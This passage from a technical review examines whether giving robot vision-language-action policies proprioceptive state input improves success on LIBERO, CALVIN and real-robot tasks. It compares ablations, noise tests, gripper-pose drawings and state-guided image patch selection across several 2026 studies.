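| Long | 85.2% | 83.2% | 85.2% | 2.0% |
| Average | 94.2% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 24.5% |

*AimBot* trained the state-free π0 separately, with zeros in place of the state, so the zeros at test time matched its training inputs. For π0 with the state, the paper reports the higher of its own result and the published one, which may exaggerate the small gap between the two models.

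*Let It Be Simple* does not explicitly say whether the researchers retrained the small policy, but that policy's error on recorded demonstrations is close to the full policy's (0.93 to 1.03 times as large), which suggests that they did.

Several differences between the two studies can't explain much of the gap:

- π0 used relative end-effector actions. The small policy's seven outputs per step match LIBERO's usual format, which is also relative.
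- Both policies receive the state in the part that produces actions.
- The small policy generates its actions in one denoising pass. Official π0 models did equally well with one pass and with ten on three of the four groups of tasks, and lost 3.4 points on the long ones.
- The small policy trained on more samples, with 50,000 steps of 64 compared with 30,000 steps of 32.

The small policy also executes ten actions between observations, while π0 executes five. When the small policy received the state, cutting the number of actions to five raised its success rate on long tasks only slightly, from 85.2% to 86.2%. Without the state, executing ten actions between observations might do more harm, but the paper does not test this.

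The most plausible explanation is the difference in vision. π0 has about 3.3 billion parameters and extensive robot pretraining, while the small policy has 109 million active parameters and uses only four of its image encoder's 27 layers. The small policy can apparently estimate the arm's pose from images that resemble the demonstrations, which would explain why the error on recordings hardly changed. That estimate may fail once the policy's own errors lead to unfamiliar images, whereas a sensor reading stays exact. The paper tentatively offers a similar explanation, that the state helps less by adding information than by presenting it in a form that is easy to learn from. Removing the state from the paper's larger version, which has 888 million active parameters, would be a good test.

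Some of the state's value to the small policy may still have come from a shortcut. Removing "the image", probably the scene camera's view, left success on the Object tasks at 96.0%, compared with 18.2% without the state. Those tasks have fixed layouts, so the arm's pose can help the policy decide where to move without a view of the scene. When restarted near the grasp, the full policy usually succeeded and the state-free one usually failed, which suggests that the state also had a legitimate use.

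Other tests of π0, like those in *AimBot*, show only a small loss without the state. When Li and colleagues masked it, performance fell by 2.0 points on Spatial, 3.0 on Object, 5.2 on Goal and 4.6 on Long. They conclude that the state helps most with tracking progress. But in *AimBot* the largest loss was on Object, so the differences between groups of tasks may be mostly chance.

### Noisy readings and absolute targets

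*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the robot's hardware and set-up but kept the LIBERO tasks the same. One test added noise to the gripper pose that the policy received, from 2 mm and 0.5 degrees up to 50 mm and 8 degrees, while the motor controller still had the true readings. Averaged over eight models, success was 93.1% with the noise and 93.2% without it.

That average understates the effect on policies that use the state. NORA and MolmoAct had the same success rates with and without noise, as expected, since they do not receive the pose. Of the policies that do, π0 lost less than a point, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 97.0% of the spatial tasks when its pose reading was completely corrupted. Although the policy could do without accurate joint readings, the controller needed them to move the arm. Adding 2 cm of noise to the controller's readings cut OpenVLA-OFT's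 success from 96.0% to 47.0%.

X-VLA was the exception, falling from 97.6% to 92.7%. It outputs absolute poses, and in a demonstration the next pose is always close to the current one, so such a policy can learn to copy the reading and add a small change. If the reading is 5 cm too high, the target will be too, unless the policy uses the images to correct it. A relative action does not contain the reading in this way. However, X-VLA is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than its actions.

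The noise did not affect the gripper's opening, so the test does not contradict the finding in *Let It Be Simple* that the small policy had trouble grasping.

### Using the state to guide vision

The state can also reach the policy through the camera images. *AimBot* draws the gripper's pose onto them. In the scene view, a line runs from the gripper to the surface it points at. In the wrist view, a crosshair marks that point, and its colour shows whether the gripper is open. π0 averaged 94.1% on LIBERO with the drawing and no state input, almost the same as with the state and no drawing. With both, it averaged 95.9%. Drawings that did not match the true pose lowered the average to 88.1%.

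The crosshair shows where the gripper is relative to a surface, and it remains correct when someone raises the table. In 15 real-robot trials with new heights, backgrounds or lighting, π0-FAST succeeded 12 times with the crosshair and 7 times without it. The trials mix several changes, so they do not show how much the crosshair helped with height. The method needs a depth image and a calibrated camera.

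Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Think Proprioceptively*, use the state to choose which parts of the images to process. Their model, ThinkProprio, extends FLOWER, a VLA with just under a billion parameters. It rounds each reading to one of 256 levels and represents each level by a token already in the language model's vocabulary. The instruction tokens and the state tokens then select image patches separately. Apart from some scaling, patch $i$, with features $v_i$, combines the guidance tokens $g_k$ most relevant to it into a query and votes for one patch:

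$$q_i = \sum_k \text{softmax}_k(v_i \cdot g_k)\, g_k, \qquad \text{vote}_i = \arg\max_j\, (q_i \cdot v_j)$$

The model keeps every patch that receives at least one vote from either the instruction-based or the state-based selection, plus one token that summarises the whole view. On CALVIN it keeps about 12 of 100 patches. The instruction-based selection contributes 8.6 on average, mostly on objects and target areas, and the state-based selection contributes 3.5, mostly around the gripper. The two selections rarely include the same patch.

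Before adding the selection, Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared ways of feeding the state to FLOWER, scoring each by the average number of CALVIN tasks completed out of five.

| Form and point of entry | Score |
|---|---|
| No state | 4.44 |
| Continuous, in the action-producing part | 4.44 |
| Continuous, in the vision-language model | 4.15 |
| Vocabulary tokens, in the vision-language model | 4.48 |

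Another of their comparisons gives 4.45 for the vocabulary tokens, so the gain over no state is negligible. The loss from the continuous version is clearer, and may occur because a newly trained projection produces features that the pretrained model cannot use well. Yet a continuous token in the same place was the best single-frame option in the multi-stage tests by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, possibly because π0.5 had already learned to handle states in its vision-language model.

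How finely the readings are rounded also matters. Cutting the number of levels from 256 to 32 lowered success on LIBERO's spatial tasks from 98.4% to 94.5%, below the 97.5% that FLOWER reached without these tokens. Using 512 levels brought no gain over 256. The levels span six standard deviations, so for a reading with a standard deviation of 10 cm, 32 levels are about 19 mm apart and 256 levels are about 2.4 mm apart.

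The complete ThinkProprio model scored 4.52 on CALVIN. Selecting patches with the instruction alone gave 3.40, and with the state alone 3.12. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary, but using only one also kept fewer patches, about 8% with the instruction and 3% with the state. Keeping a random half of the patches gave 4.24. Testing a model that selects 12% of patches with the instruction alone would show whether the instruction-only score was lower because selection lacked the state or because too few patches were kept.

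On a real robot, ThinkProprio succeeded in 249 of 280 trials and FLOWER in 226. In simulation, ThinkProprio needed 22 ms per step and FLOWER 52 ms. None of these tests moved objects outside the range of the demonstrations, so they do not show whether using the state to choose image regions avoids the shortcut.

### Contact, hidden objects and missing images

The state has helped most where the images lack something the policy needs. *META-Robot* (2026) tests this with a simulated task in which the gripper must pick up a thin, rigid sheet lying flat on a table. The cameras hardly show whether the fingers have touched the sheet or the tabletop, so the robot descends slowly and uses internal feedback to adjust its grasp. Success was 78% with the state and 50% without it. The researchers designed the task because their usual benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, has no tasks that depend heavily on internal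 feedback.

A task's need for precision may not be enough to make the joint state useful. Knobs and switches also require exact movements, but in the study by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, including the joint state changed success on them by only −1.2 to 3.3 points. The three cameras may already have shown most of what those tasks required.

How much the joint state helps with a hidden object depends on whether the object's position is fixed. The state could help in Lu and colleagues' pushing task because the target behind the wall never moved. If the target had moved between trials, the same joint readings would have led the arm to the old position. The state is more reliable for an object hidden between the fingers, because the gripper's opening indicates that it is there wherever the arm goes.

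In tests by Suh and colleagues, the joint state helped policies keep hold of objects and finish more tasks when a camera image went black, but it helped much less when the image froze on an outdated scene.
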